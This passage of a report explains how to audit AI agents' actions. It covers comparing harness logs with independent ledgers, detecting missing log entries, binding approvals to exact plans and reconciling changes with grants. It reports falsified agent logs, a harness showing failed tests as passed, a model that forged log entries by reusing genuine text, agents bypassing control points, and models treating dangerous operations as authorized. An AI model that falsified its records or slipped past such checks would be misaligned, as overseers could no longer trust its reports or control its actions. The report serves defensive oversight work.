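Omissions were especially hard to detect, because a missing entry leaves no suspicious text for a reader to question. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude caught every log with the added paragraph. DeepSeek rejected 11 of those 14, the same number as for honest logs, so it did not tell them apart.

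The same models used the logs to name the software fault correctly in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. But when asked what share of their quotations were supported by more than the agent's own words, they gave figures that were 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A company that asks a model to review its agents' logs may therefore get a correct diagnosis along with unjustified confidence in the evidence.

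#### Adding a second record

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so the researchers put recorders at both points. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply. Another recorder logged the processes that ran and the files that changed. The researchers kept the ledger of these records outside the harness.

A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Anything only in the ledger was an omission from the log, and anything only in the log was a fabrication or a rewrite. The comparison caught every falsehood in the 28 false logs from aider.

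A harness may legitimately write some text of its own, so someone has to decide which differences to excuse, and the test is fairer if those rules are fixed in advance. In November 2026 the researchers committed their rules and exceptions before starting 84 new runs, using three harnesses and a model from a third company. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check, which looks for each log item in the ledger, flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

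Listing exceptions before or after seeing the logs can change the result. In an earlier set, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions named beforehand. After the researchers had seen those logs and extended the list, it flagged one. To check that the rules were not too loose to flag anything, they also compared 199 unaltered logs with ledgers from runs of other tasks, and the check flagged all 199.

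Two more harnesses, tested later under the same rules, gave similar results. The comparison reported 52 of 56 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of 56 unaltered logs.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false log entries that would pass the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused genuine text succeeded because the check tested only whether the text appeared in the ledger, not how many times. A stricter version, which generally lets each ledger entry account for only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. Anyone matching payments to approvals could make the same mistake by letting one approval cover two identical payments.

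#### The calls that SWE-agent dropped

The check in the other direction, from the ledger to the log, found real discrepancies in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs. All 15 logs came from SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that the researchers ran as released. Its saved logs omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent, with at least one call missing in 19 of the 28 runs.

Of the missing calls, 21 came in replies that contained several calls, but SWE-agent accepts only one at a time. Another 14 had an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and two are unexplained. SWE-agent rejected the 35 explained calls and notified the model, but saved neither the calls nor the rejections. Nobody had tampered with anything, and the logs looked complete.

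SWE-agent refused these calls, so most of the missing entries are attempts, not changes. They would matter little to an auditor who only wanted to know what had changed, but an auditor who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do would get a wrong answer for about two-thirds of the runs.

#### Limits of the outside ledger

The ledger's record of model traffic contains only what passed between the harness and the model, so it omits a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. One of the two missed alterations was in that output, where the log showed a failed test as passed. The process recorder captures a test's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded, but not its output. In a separate experiment, a harness reported failing tests as passed to both the model and its own log. The exit codes exposed this in all 11 runs where it happened, with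 no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

The main comparison does not match processes and file changes against the harness's log, because the log has no corresponding entries. The figure of 64 out of 66 therefore measures how well an outside record exposes a false transcript of the agent's conversation, not how many changes to the outside world the ledger would capture. The tasks were also short, at most seven minutes each, and ran in a sandbox with a single way out.

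The biggest limitation is probably that the operator, who runs the sandbox and the ledger, can rewrite the ledger. Whoever owns the database can remove its protections. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and the copies matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Where no outside copy exists, the researchers call the ledger "a consistency check under the operator's control". The same applies to a company that investigates itself with its own ledger.

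The added delay and storage seem small. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, but would have taken up only 1.08 times as much without repeated copies. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which few users would notice, for a design that checks and records each action before it runs.

### When the independent record fails

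In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of its cloud customers' security logs. Business Insider first reported the loss, quoting a customer notice that dated it from 2 to 19 September. Some services took longer to recover. According to Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024), the fault began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and sign-in and activity logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, may be incomplete from 5 September to 3 October. The losses also affected Sentinel and Azure Monitor, which many customers use to detect suspicious activity.

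According to Microsoft's review of the incident, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, the fault came from a fix for another problem in the logging service, which could lock up the part of the monitoring software that uploaded logs. The software kept collecting entries and saving them on the local machine, and it uploaded them after a restart. But if the local storage filled up before the restart, new entries permanently overwrote the oldest ones.

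The customers' services kept running normally, so no outage alerted the customers to the fault. Microsoft noticed it on 5 September and began restarting the affected software as a workaround by 19 September. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had notified all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been notified.

Neither the customers nor their AI agents controlled these logs, so most auditors would have considered them independent. But a customer that compared them with its approvals for September might have found no unmatched changes only because a bug had left those changes out of the logs.

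Recorders on individual machines can fail in the same way. Trend Micro warned customers that a faulty August build could stop its sensor from starting. Affected machines sent no monitoring data until the sensor ran again, and the company said it could not fill in the missing period later.

### Noticing a gap

The simplest way to detect missing entries is to number them. If the store receives entries 41 and 43, 42 is missing. The recorder has to assign the number when it collects the event. In Microsoft's case, numbers assigned at collection would have shown a gap where the software had overwritten old entries, while numbers assigned at upload would have continued without a break.

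A gap in the sequence numbers shows only when a later entry arrives, so the numbers can't reveal a complete stoppage while it lasts. To make a stoppage detectable, the recorder can send a heartbeat, a short entry at a fixed interval, even if nothing else has happened. With a heartbeat every minute and an alarm after three misses, the organization would learn of a complete stoppage within a few minutes, whereas Microsoft took more than two days.

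The heartbeat has to travel the same path as the real log entries. In Microsoft's software, only the uploading had failed, so a separate signal that the program was running might have continued throughout. The alarm also needs to run outside that path. Microsoft warned that customers' alerts based on the affected logs might have failed too.

Sharif's format adds session-level checks. The closing entry should give the number of entries, and monitoring software should flag any session without one. After a crash, the agent has to add an entry that documents the gap. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, so that a start without an end stands out. But if the recorder was down for the entire phase, both markers will be missing.

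Comparing totals from two records can catch some of the rest. If the shop's gateway forwarded 1,000 successful changes in an hour and the database logged 940, 60 changes are unaccounted for. In the Microsoft incident, one of the services, which signs software for customers, undercharged them because its signing logs were incomplete. A customer that had counted its own requests could have detected the missing entries by comparing its count with its bill.

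None of these alarms would reliably have caught the problem in Copilot Studio, where the log kept receiving entries but left out certain kinds. Datadog Security Labs found it by making test changes. An organization can routinely make a harmless change of each important kind and check that it appears in the effect record within the usual delay. It should repeat the tests after a fix, because two of Microsoft's four repaired events stopped appearing reliably within weeks.

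When an organization finds a gap in its records, it should treat what happened in that period as unknown rather than assume there were no unauthorized changes. If it has copies of the data from before and after the gap, comparing them will show the net differences, but probably not who made them.

### Telling an agent's changes from its user's

Even a complete effect record may not show whether a person or their agent made a change, as in the GitLab example, where the agent shared its user's login. If the company requires approval for the agent's changes but not for the user's, an auditor cannot tell which entries should have a grant. The auditor could miss an unauthorized change by the agent or mistake the user's ordinary edits for one.

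The best solution is to give the agent its own identity. In the design by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, an agent has a short-lived credential tied to a key that the agent generates and keeps. The credential should also mark its holder as an AI agent, and the log separately names the person on whose behalf it acts. An entry might list "agent 17" as the actor and Maria as the user it was acting for. Whoever issues the credential should add the marker, because if the agent's software fills it in for each request, the log again depends on what the agent reports about itself.

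When one agent passes work to another, the record needs to show the whole chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows agent B calling an outside service but doesn't show that agent A gave it the task. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that each agent add itself to the chain without removing or reordering the agents before it.

Some services allow only one account or charge for each additional one. If the agent and Maria share an account, the organization can route all of the agent's traffic through a gateway with its own network address, so that the service's log can show which requests came from that address. Dai and colleagues could attribute traffic this way because they confined each run to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection to anywhere else succeeded in the 84 runs. Without that confinement, a request from Maria's usual address might still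 be the agent's.

Changes are hardest to attribute when an agent shares a browser with its user on the same laptop. Both use the same account and network address, and operating system records show the same program opening the connection. The speed of the clicks may hint at who made a change, but it is weak evidence. The user may not remember what they did three weeks ago, or may prefer to blame the agent. The safest approach is to treat every change under the shared account as possibly the agent's until other evidence accounts for it. This creates extra work for the people who have to explain unmatched changes, so they may soon prefer to give the agent its own account.

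## Recording approvals so that they can be matched to changes

Once the shop's agent has its own account, the firewall's log can show that agent 17 added a rule at 14:37, but not whether anybody authorized it. For that an auditor needs the authorization record, with entries specific enough to compare with a change. A thumbs-up in a chat channel makes sense to the people who were there, but six months later an auditor may find that it matches no change, or that it could match almost any of them.

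### What a grant must contain

Suppose a new reporting server needs to read the orders database, and the agent asks to open the database's firewall to the server. Here are a useful record and a useless record of the same approval.

| | Useful record | Useless record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | G-2207 | None |
| Requester | Agent 17, acting for Maria | "Agent" |
| Approver | Daniel, network security | "Approved" |
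| Action and arguments | Add a rule allowing port 5432 from address 10.4.8.20 only | "Update firewall" |
| Target | Firewall in front of the orders database | Not stated |
| Policy version | Network policy 14 | Not stated |
| Valid | 2 December 2026, 14:00 to 16:00 UTC | "2 December" |
| Number of uses | One | Not stated |

Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the database port to every address on the internet. The change is unmatched under the useful record, but the useless record covers it because it is also an update to the firewall.

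The other fields rule out other false matches. The two names show that the requester did not approve the request. The policy version lets an auditor judge Daniel's decision by the rules in force that day. The time limit and the number of uses stop an old approval from covering the same change if it is repeated in January.

The identifier has to be sent with the change, so that the firewall's log includes G-2207 beside the new rule. The pointer in the Linux kernel's log served the same purpose. However, an identifier only helps an auditor find the grant. An agent could attach G-2207 to any change, so the auditor still has to compare the details of the change with those of the grant.

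A grant can also cover a bounded set of actions, such as refunds of up to €50 on orders from the past 30 days, if a program can test the bounds. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) defines a boundary as B = (μ, ρ, τ, Ω), where μ is the action, ρ the resources, τ the time limits and Ω the obligations. An obligation is a condition that must hold when the action runs. For example, a server must no longer be receiving traffic when the agent shuts it down. After approval, the paper's system issues a temporary credential EI that must satisfy Scope(EI) ⪯ B, which means the credential may be narrower than the boundary on any of the four points but never broader.

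### Binding an approval to an exact plan

Terraform, a tool that builds and changes infrastructure from written definitions, can save a list of intended changes as a plan file and carry it out later. A tutorial from HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, shows that applying the saved file performs "exactly these actions." An organization can use a digest of that file to tie an approval to it:

1. The agent's software saves the plan for the new firewall rule.
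2. The authorization server computes the file's digest, say 9f3c, and shows Daniel the changes in the file.
3. Daniel approves, and the server adds 9f3c to grant G-2207.
4. The executor, which alone holds the firewall's credentials, computes the digest of the file it is about to apply and refuses any file whose digest is not 9f3c.

If the agent swaps in another plan after step 3, the digests differ and no change is made. Daniel must see text generated from the plan file itself. If he sees only the agent's summary, he may approve the digest of a plan he never read.

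The organization should also keep the readable version of the plan, because an auditor with only the plan file might not be able to display it. In a HashiCorp forum post, *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user got an error message when trying to display a plan while Terraform was applying it, and again after Terraform had stopped.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much this kind of binding helps. In its system, a policy gate decides on each action and a separate executor carries it out. At first the approval's digest covered only the description of an action, not the file that would run. In a live test, two of seven attempts to alter an approved file deleted a decoy. After the approval covered the file's exact bytes, none of the seven ran. Across 31 altered actions and misused approvals, adding the executor's own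 check of the file raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

An earlier version also sometimes let an agent use an approval twice. It blocked 77.8% of such attempts, and all of them after Jing made approvals single-use. The fault was hard to see because the recorded decision looked ordinary, and it was found only when a test replayed a used approval. The executor now records each use itself, so a failure elsewhere can't make an approval valid again unnoticed.

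### Checking again at execution

Daniel might approve the plan at ten in the morning, and the executor might not apply it until four. The digest proves that the plan is the one he approved, but the plan may no longer suit the firewall, which could have changed in those six hours.

Terraform has a partial safeguard. It keeps a snapshot of the infrastructure it manages, and each new snapshot gets a higher serial number. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that a saved plan includes the serial number of the snapshot it was based on and an identifier for that series of snapshots. When somebody applies the plan, Terraform compares both with the latest snapshot and rejects the plan if either differs.

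This check is too strict because any new snapshot makes the plan stale, even one unrelated to the firewall. It is also too loose. If an engineer edits the firewall by hand, Terraform's snapshot doesn't change until Terraform next reads the firewall's settings, so the old plan may still pass. The executor should read the live rules as well. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests making a fresh plan and comparing its text with the old one, which would also show Daniel what he needs to approve again.

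An agent's authority can also change while an approved action waits to run. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent with a queued order, which the system approved under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42. A worker that treats queued orders as already approved would send it. In Shajari's design, the last component before the market compares the versions and refuses to send the order. A system that checked only for policy edits would miss the change, because nobody edited a policy.

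*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) also requires the gateway to reload the current request, policy and other facts and decide again before it acts on an approved draft. Zhu and Wang did not test that step. Even a fresh check leaves a short gap before the change is made, unless the target system can check and make the change in a single operation.

### Confirmation versus grant

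Some harnesses pause before a risky tool call, ask the user to click "Allow", and log the click. This log entry is a confirmation written by the software under audit. A grant, by contrast, comes from a separate authorization server, which decides on the request and issues a credential that the target system can check.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards could cover agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Under the July text, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a click in the agent's interface does not by itself amount to authorization. The agent has to turn the click into a grant from the authorization server before it accesses the protected system.

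The authorization server can send a notification to Maria's phone. She approves or refuses there, and the agent never handles her password. According to the draft, the protocol for this doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises halfway through a task.

Another IETF draft, *Txn Challenge* (2026), lets the system that would make the change require approval for that specific transaction, because the system can't always detect a confirmation given inside an agent framework. The approver need not be the user the agent is working for, so Daniel could approve a request from Maria's agent. A third draft, *OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026), would have the authorization server add cryptographic proof of the user's confirmation to the grant.

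The July text also lists what every audit entry must contain, including the agent, the user it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision and a transaction identifier. The list is a sensible minimum for investigating an incident, but it is not enough to match approvals to changes because it does not expressly require the approver's name, the action's arguments, the expiry time or the number of uses.

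A model's belief that it has been authorized is poor evidence that it has, so telling the model to get approval is a poor substitute for the server. Jing gave three models a prompt that required explicit approval for dangerous actions, and tested each model five times on each of 150 cases. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This measure was strict, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone might answer its own request. But one model treated the words "please execute this" as authorization, and the five answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

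### Batches, standing permissions and delegation

If Maria selects 200 refunds and approves them with one click, the grant should list every order number and amount, or include the digest of a saved list. An auditor can then match each refund to a line and spot a 201st refund that has no matching line. Each line should authorize only one refund, or the agent could pay the same customer twice. A grant for "December refunds" would authorize both the extra refund and the double payment.

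A standing permission, such as "agent 17 may change firewall rules", is nearly worthless for matching, because it matches every firewall change the agent makes. In He and Yu's simulated cloud, standing credentials let an agent change 450 resources on average, whereas each approval in their design covered one. Standing permissions are reasonable for routine, low-risk changes, but an auditor should count changes that match only a standing permission separately from those approved individually. The record also needs the time of any revocation, since the IETF text forbids systems from relying on a stored approval once it is known to be revoked.

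Delegation can hide overspending. Suppose Maria allows agent A to issue refunds of up to €500 in total, and agent A divides the work among six other agents with a limit of €100 each. Every refund could match the grant of the agent that issued it, but the refunds could total €600. Each delegated grant should therefore include the identifier of the grant it came from, so that the auditor can add up all the refunds issued under Maria's original grant. The July draft puts only one agent and one user in an access token, which isn't enough for a chain of several agents. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu et al., 2026) proposes combining existing standards to cover delegation over several steps and evidence of the user's consent.

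### Emergency access

At 03:12, someone is flooding the shop's website with traffic and nobody in network security answers the phone, so the agent blocks a range of addresses. Daniel approves the block at 09:30. If the grant records only the date, the change will match it as though he had approved the block in advance. The grant needs the times of both the block and the approval, and a mark that the approval came later. Daniel's approval explains the change, but the change was still unauthorized when the agent made it.

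Deciding the emergency rules beforehand works better. In He and Yu's design, an emergency change needs fewer approvals but still requires a recorded request, a narrow credential, a full record and a review afterwards. Emergency credentials typically last 120 seconds, compared with 300 for ordinary destructive actions. The change then matches an emergency grant as soon as it happens, and the review is a separate entry with its own deadline. An auditor can look for missed reviews and for teams that declare emergencies too often, such as every week.

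### Source code

Software developers probably have the most advanced records of this kind. Git, the most widely used version control system, identifies each commit (a recorded change) by a digest of its content. An approval that names a commit therefore applies to exact bytes.

*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes how the Guix project checks its commits. The repository contains a file that lists the keys of people allowed to commit. A commit is authentic only if it is signed with a key listed in that file in every parent commit, meaning every commit that directly precedes it. Someone already on the list therefore has to sign the commit that adds a new committer. Anyone with a copy of the repository can run the check. A valid signature shows that the signer had standing permission to commit, but not that anyone else looked at the change.

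Commit signatures also don't cover changes to branches. A branch is a name, such as "main", that points to the latest accepted commit. If somebody moves "main" back to last year's version, with last year's security holes, every commit signature is still valid. The tool gittuf therefore keeps a signed log in the repository that records changes to branches and other such names. The repository also holds a policy that lists whose keys may change which branch. To check a branch, a person with a copy of the repository goes through the log, verifies each signature and compares the signer with the policy. If somebody has moved the branch without adding a log entry, the branch points to a different commit from the one recorded in the log.

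SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of standards against tampering with software, mentions gittuf as one way to manage keys and protect branches. SLSA's *Source* sets out the four levels for source code in version 1.2. From level 2, the hosting system must produce evidence about each revision when the branch changes. Level 3 requires the system to enforce the organization's rules continuously, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

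Their approval covers only the final revision, so if the author edits the code during the review, somebody has to review the edit too. It also covers only one context, usually one branch of one repository. The digest and the target field limit the firewall grant in the same ways.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two AI agents can't satisfy the two-person rule by approving each other's work. An organization may give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception from review, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A program that only updates version numbers can meet that condition, but a coding agent that acts on whatever text it reads arguably can't. However, the wording of the condition covers the robot's code and not its instructions.

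#### What happens after a lapse

SLSA tracks each rule from a particular starting revision and doesn't cover earlier ones. Suppose a company turned on mandatory review in January 2024. In December 2026 an engineer switches it off for ten minutes to get an urgent fix out, and one unreviewed commit reaches the main branch. The company can no longer claim continuous review since 2024, even if it lists the ten minutes as an exception. It has to establish continuity again, starting from a new revision after the rule is back on.

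The reset is severe, but it suits the problem. Even if a control ran 99.99% of the time, a commit that went unreviewed during the gap is part of every later version of the software. Consumers may not notice the reset, however, because SLSA lists adding the length of continuity to its summary certificates only as a future possibility. A project can currently earn the same level after one day of enforcement as after three years.

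### Treating missing evidence as missing authorization

He and Yu are equally strict about individual changes by AI agents: "Missing evidence is not an observability gap; it is an authorization failure." On this view, if the shop can't produce the grant for a firewall rule, it should treat the rule as unauthorized, regardless of what Daniel remembers.

The system keeps a single record of each request, from its submission to its outcome. It first puts the agent's request in a standard form, adds facts about the target and the current policy, and assembles a structured file called a "Justification Proof", which contains the proposed change, the context, the policy, the risk and the boundary B. Several evaluators then judge the same file. If A⁺ is the set of evaluators that approve and A⁻ the set that reject, the request passes when |A⁺| ≥ k, |A⁻| < r and no evaluator with a veto has rejected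 it. The thresholds k and r depend on the risk. In the prototype, which has seven evaluators of five kinds, a high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three kinds. A broker issues the temporary credential only after the request passes.

The researchers He and Yu ran 10,000 simulated requests through the prototype. It stopped or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones, while an ordinary policy check let 336 through. Auditors could reconstruct the full history of 9,991 requests, compared with 2,300 under standing credentials and standard logs. The other nine failed because the researchers had deliberately destroyed outside receipts. When they split the combined record into separate logs, the share of requests that could be reconstructed fell to 52.1%, which supports keeping an approval and its outcome in the same record. The average decision took 58 milliseconds, not counting any wait for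 a human.

The perfect scores mean less because He and Yu chose the unsafe requests and present the results as a test of whether the software does what they designed it to do. The rule is also easier to enforce before a change than after it. The broker issues no credential without an approved file, but if the system loses the record of an outcome, the change has already happened, and marking it unauthorized can only prompt an investigation.

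#### Approvals that go missing

An organization that adopts this rule must make sure it doesn't lose its own grants. Jing's ledger, which holds every decision and execution, was complete when actions ran one after another. When two processes wrote to it at once, it silently lost 9.66% of records, and with eight it lost 31.32%. At the higher rate, nearly a third of authorized changes could look unauthorized. A lock that lets only one process write at a time cut the losses to zero in the tests but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The software also skipped damaged entries without a warning, so Jing recommends counting them separately.

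Jing's results also show how much of the protection came from controls other than approvals. Of 117 disguised dangerous commands, 98.3% got through with no controls, 30.8% with the gate and executor, and 7.7% with a simulated operating system sandbox added. A rerun with the real sandbox gave a similar 7.6% (5 of 66), but the five commands that took effect were not the five the simulation had predicted, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

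The sandbox also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks that the gate had approved, because the two had different lists of folders where the agent could write. Each refusal leaves a grant with no matching change. The executor should record the refusal, or an auditor may look for a change that never happened.

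## Matching changes to approvals

The shop can now compare its two records, but its auditor needs an exact test of whether a particular grant authorizes a particular change. Without one, two people could reconcile the same records and get different answers.

### The property to test

A change counts as authorized if the authorization record contains a grant that meets four conditions:

- Somebody issued it before the change happened.
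- It was still valid when the change happened.
- It covers the action, target and arguments of the change.
- If it is good for only one use, no other change relies on it.

Let E be the set of changes in scope and G the set of grants. Every change was authorized if some function m assigns each change e a grant m(e) such that

issued(m(e)) < time(e), time(e) ∈ valid(m(e)), and details(e) ∈ scope(m(e)),

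and no grant g has more than uses(g) changes assigned to it. A single-use grant has uses(g) = 1, and a standing permission has no limit.

The auditor can check timing, validity and scope one change at a time, but must check the limit on uses across all the changes together. Suppose the log shows two identical €40 refunds on order 1182. Each refund matches the grant when checked alone, so the auditor finds the double payment only by noticing that both rely on the same grant.

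### The same property in cryptography

In the 1990s, cryptographers needed a very similar property to define what it means for a protocol to prove who sent a message. Their version goes back to Woo and Lam's *A semantic model for authentication protocols* (1993). The best-known method at the time required users to translate each message into a logical formula, which could itself cause problems, as Lam recalls in *A formal model for verifying security protocols*. Woo and Lam instead reasoned about every sequence of events that a protocol could produce.

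*Typing One-to-One and One-to-Many Correspondences in Security Protocols* (Gordon and Jeffrey, 2002) explains the idea with Alice, who sends instructions to her banker, Bob. A begin-event marks Alice issuing an instruction, and an end-event marks Bob accepting it. Woo and Lam's "correspondence assertion" is that in every run, each end-event has its own earlier begin-event with the same label. If this holds, nobody can replay Alice's order for one transfer to trick Bob into making it twice. For an AI agent, issuing a grant is the begin-event and the change is the end-event.

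Gordon and Jeffrey also define a looser version, in which one begin-event can justify many end-events. This is enough when repetition does no harm, for example when Alice asks for her balance and Bob sends it twice. A standing permission needs only the loose version, but a single-use grant needs the strict one. To keep track, they imagine a store of permissions. Each begin-event adds a permission and each end-event removes one, so an end-event with no permission left to remove is a violation. A reconciliation program can do the same by giving each grant a counter of remaining uses.

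*A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) ranks authentication properties by strength. *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2023) restates Lowe's four levels, which apply fairly directly to a refund that Daniel is supposed to have approved.

| Lowe's level | What it would establish about the refund |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | Daniel approved something |
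| Weak agreement | Daniel approved something for agent 17 |
| Non-injective agreement | Daniel approved this refund for agent 17 |
| Injective agreement | Daniel approved this refund for agent 17, and the agent paid it only once |

A ticket number typed into a log often establishes little more than aliveness. Single-use grants need injective agreement.

Lowe's definitions also required Alice's event to come before Bob's. Wilson and colleagues prove that protocol designers can drop that condition. If Bob could accept an instruction before Alice sent it, an attacker able to block messages could end the run immediately after Bob's acceptance. That run would contain an acceptance with no instruction, so the protocol would fail the test anyway. An auditor still has to check the times, because the argument relies on every run that the protocol could produce, and the auditor has the record of only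 one. Without that check, a grant issued at 09:30 would cover a change made at 03:12.

*Automatic Verification of Correspondences for Security Protocols* (Blanchet, 2008) describes a tool that automatically proved correspondences for various published protocols in less than a second each, with no limit on the number of sessions. Such a proof covers only a model of the protocol, so it would not cover a change made with the shop's old database password.

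### The procedure

1. Fix the scope and the period. List the systems, the kinds of change, and the start and end times, and write down any exclusions before looking at the data.
2. Put both records in the same form, with one time zone, one unit for amounts and one name for each account.
3. Join the records on the grant identifier.
4. For each pair, check that the grant covers the arguments and was valid at the time, and subtract one from its remaining uses.
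5. Trace each automatic change to the authorized change that set it up.
6. Match what is left by content and time.
7. Classify every change that still has no grant.

Exclusions come first because they can hide any mismatch. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) proposes a format for comparing a database's own activity counters with the receipts that a gateway writes. Under this format, the operator must declare its exclusion rules in a versioned profile, and the result must show how many items each rule removed. Excluding routine database housekeeping is legitimate, but a rule that hides what the auditor is looking for would pass the same technical checks. A digest of the profile shows which rules the operator used, but somebody still has to judge whether they were reasonable.

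Automatic changes need their own step because nobody approves them individually. If Daniel approves a rule that keeps between 4 and 20 web servers running depending on traffic, the system may add and remove servers all day. For each change, the auditor checks that the scaling system made it, that the approved version of the rule was in force, and that the number of servers stayed within the limits. If an agent edited the rule without approval, no change made under the edited rule can be matched to an approval.

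Matching by content is harder when several grants are alike. Suppose refund A fits grants 1 and 2, but refund B fits only grant 1. A program that gives grant 1 to refund A because A came first will report B as unmatched, even though A could have used grant 2. A standard maximum-matching algorithm avoids this by finding an assignment that covers as many changes as possible. If a change is still unmatched, at least one change had no grant, though it may be impossible to tell which from the records.

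### Approvals with no change

The auditor then works in the other direction, from each grant to the change it authorized. A grant may have no matching change because the agent abandoned the task or the executor refused a stale plan. This doesn't violate the property. Gordon and Jeffrey likewise don't require every begin-event to have an end-event, since Alice's instruction may never reach Bob. If an unused grant hasn't expired, the shop should consider revoking it, because the agent could still use it.

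A change that appears in the executor's log but not in the effect record is more worrying. The effect record may be incomplete, and if it is missing an approved change, it could be missing unapproved ones too. Looking up each logged change in the effect record is therefore an easy way to test the record. Doğru lists other explanations, such as a counter that somebody reset, software that merged several database statements into one, or a receipt for something that never happened.

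### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Over one week, the shop's effect record lists 1,000 changes by its agents.

| Result | Entries | Does it count against complete mediation? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by identifier | 940 | No |
| Autoscaling, traced to an approved rule | 35 | No, because the shop's scope treats approval of the rule as enough |
| Matched by content | 15 | No, because the gateway's log shows them |
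| Emergency changes approved later | 6 | Yes |
| Duplicate events | 3 | No |
| Unexplained | 1 | Yes, until somebody explains it |

The 15 changes matched by content came through an old interface with no field for the identifier. The auditor has to check authorization and mediation separately for these changes, because a refund could match its grant without having passed through the control point. For example, Daniel could approve a refund and the agent could then pay it with the old database password. The shop can rule this out because the gateway logged all 15 requests.

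The six emergency changes blocked addresses during the attack on the website. The agent made them with an emergency account that connects directly to the firewall, so they bypassed the control point, and Daniel's approval the next morning doesn't change that.

The three duplicates appeared in the residue because each looked like a second use of a single-use grant. Each has the same event number as an earlier entry, and the account balance changed only once for each pair, so the log recorded the same payment twice. If the balance had changed twice, the second payment would be an unmatched change.

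That leaves 997 real changes, of which seven count against complete mediation. The shop can say that it authorized 990 of them (99.3%) in advance, but not that it authorized every change. The auditor should probably spend most of the next day on the one unexplained change.

### An experiment with planted bypasses

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, tested reconciliation on changes deliberately made to bypass the control point. In the paper's design, agents can only submit proposals. A central service checks each proposal against the current policy and facts and, if it accepts the proposal, puts a command in an outbox. A relay sends the command to an outside service, which makes the change and writes its own journal. A reconciler compares that journal with the central service's records.

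Salas ran the same work in three arms. In two of them, a direct credential also let some effects reach the outside service without going through the central service.

| Arm | Authorized commands | Effects that happened | Direct effects | Bypasses detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully mediated, with reconciliation | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypass, no reconciliation | 18 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Bypass, with reconciliation | 18 | 26 | 8 | 8 |

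Without reconciliation, the central service's records did not show the eight direct effects. An auditor could still reconstruct the service's whole history from those records, and it would look complete. Reconciliation detected all eight effects, each within 61 to 130 milliseconds, under the 250-millisecond limit Salas had set in advance. It raised no false alarms in the fully mediated arm.

This is a clear demonstration of the principle on a small and easy case. All the services ran on one computer, the proposals were recordings of earlier model output, and Salas built the setup so that the journal was complete. The relay also gave every command a stable identity, so the reconciler probably never had to handle anything as ambiguous as the shop's 15 content matches. A company can't estimate from eight detections out of eight what share of real bypasses it would catch.

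The reconciler detected changes only after they took effect, and it did not reverse them. Salas therefore recommends sending every change through the central service wherever an organization can enforce that. Where it can't, for example because an agent needs a local credential or has to work offline, the organization should delegate as few kinds of change as possible to a local control point. If separate credentials can still reach the target system, the organization should reconcile against a complete journal that somebody else controls. Salas says this control works after the effect and is "not a substitute for mediation when prevention matters." For the shop, reconciliation might be enough for a wrong stock level that staff can correct the next day, but a refund to a thief's account needs a control point that can refuse it.

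### False alarms, clocks and late entries

In a real system, authorized changes can go unmatched for many reasons. For example, the two records may use different clocks. Suppose the database records a change at 14:00:01, just inside a period that began at 14:00:00. If the gateway's clock is three seconds slow, it stamps the receipt 13:59:58, which is outside the period, so the change looks like a bypass. Doğru reports a measured case in which a three-second difference caused this kind of false alarm.

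Doğru calls such an item "indeterminate" if a receipt for it exists just outside the period. The operator must declare how far apart the clocks may be, and the software may not assume they agree. Most managers would like a single coverage percentage, but indeterminate items may not be included in one, because counting them as either matched or missing would be a guess.

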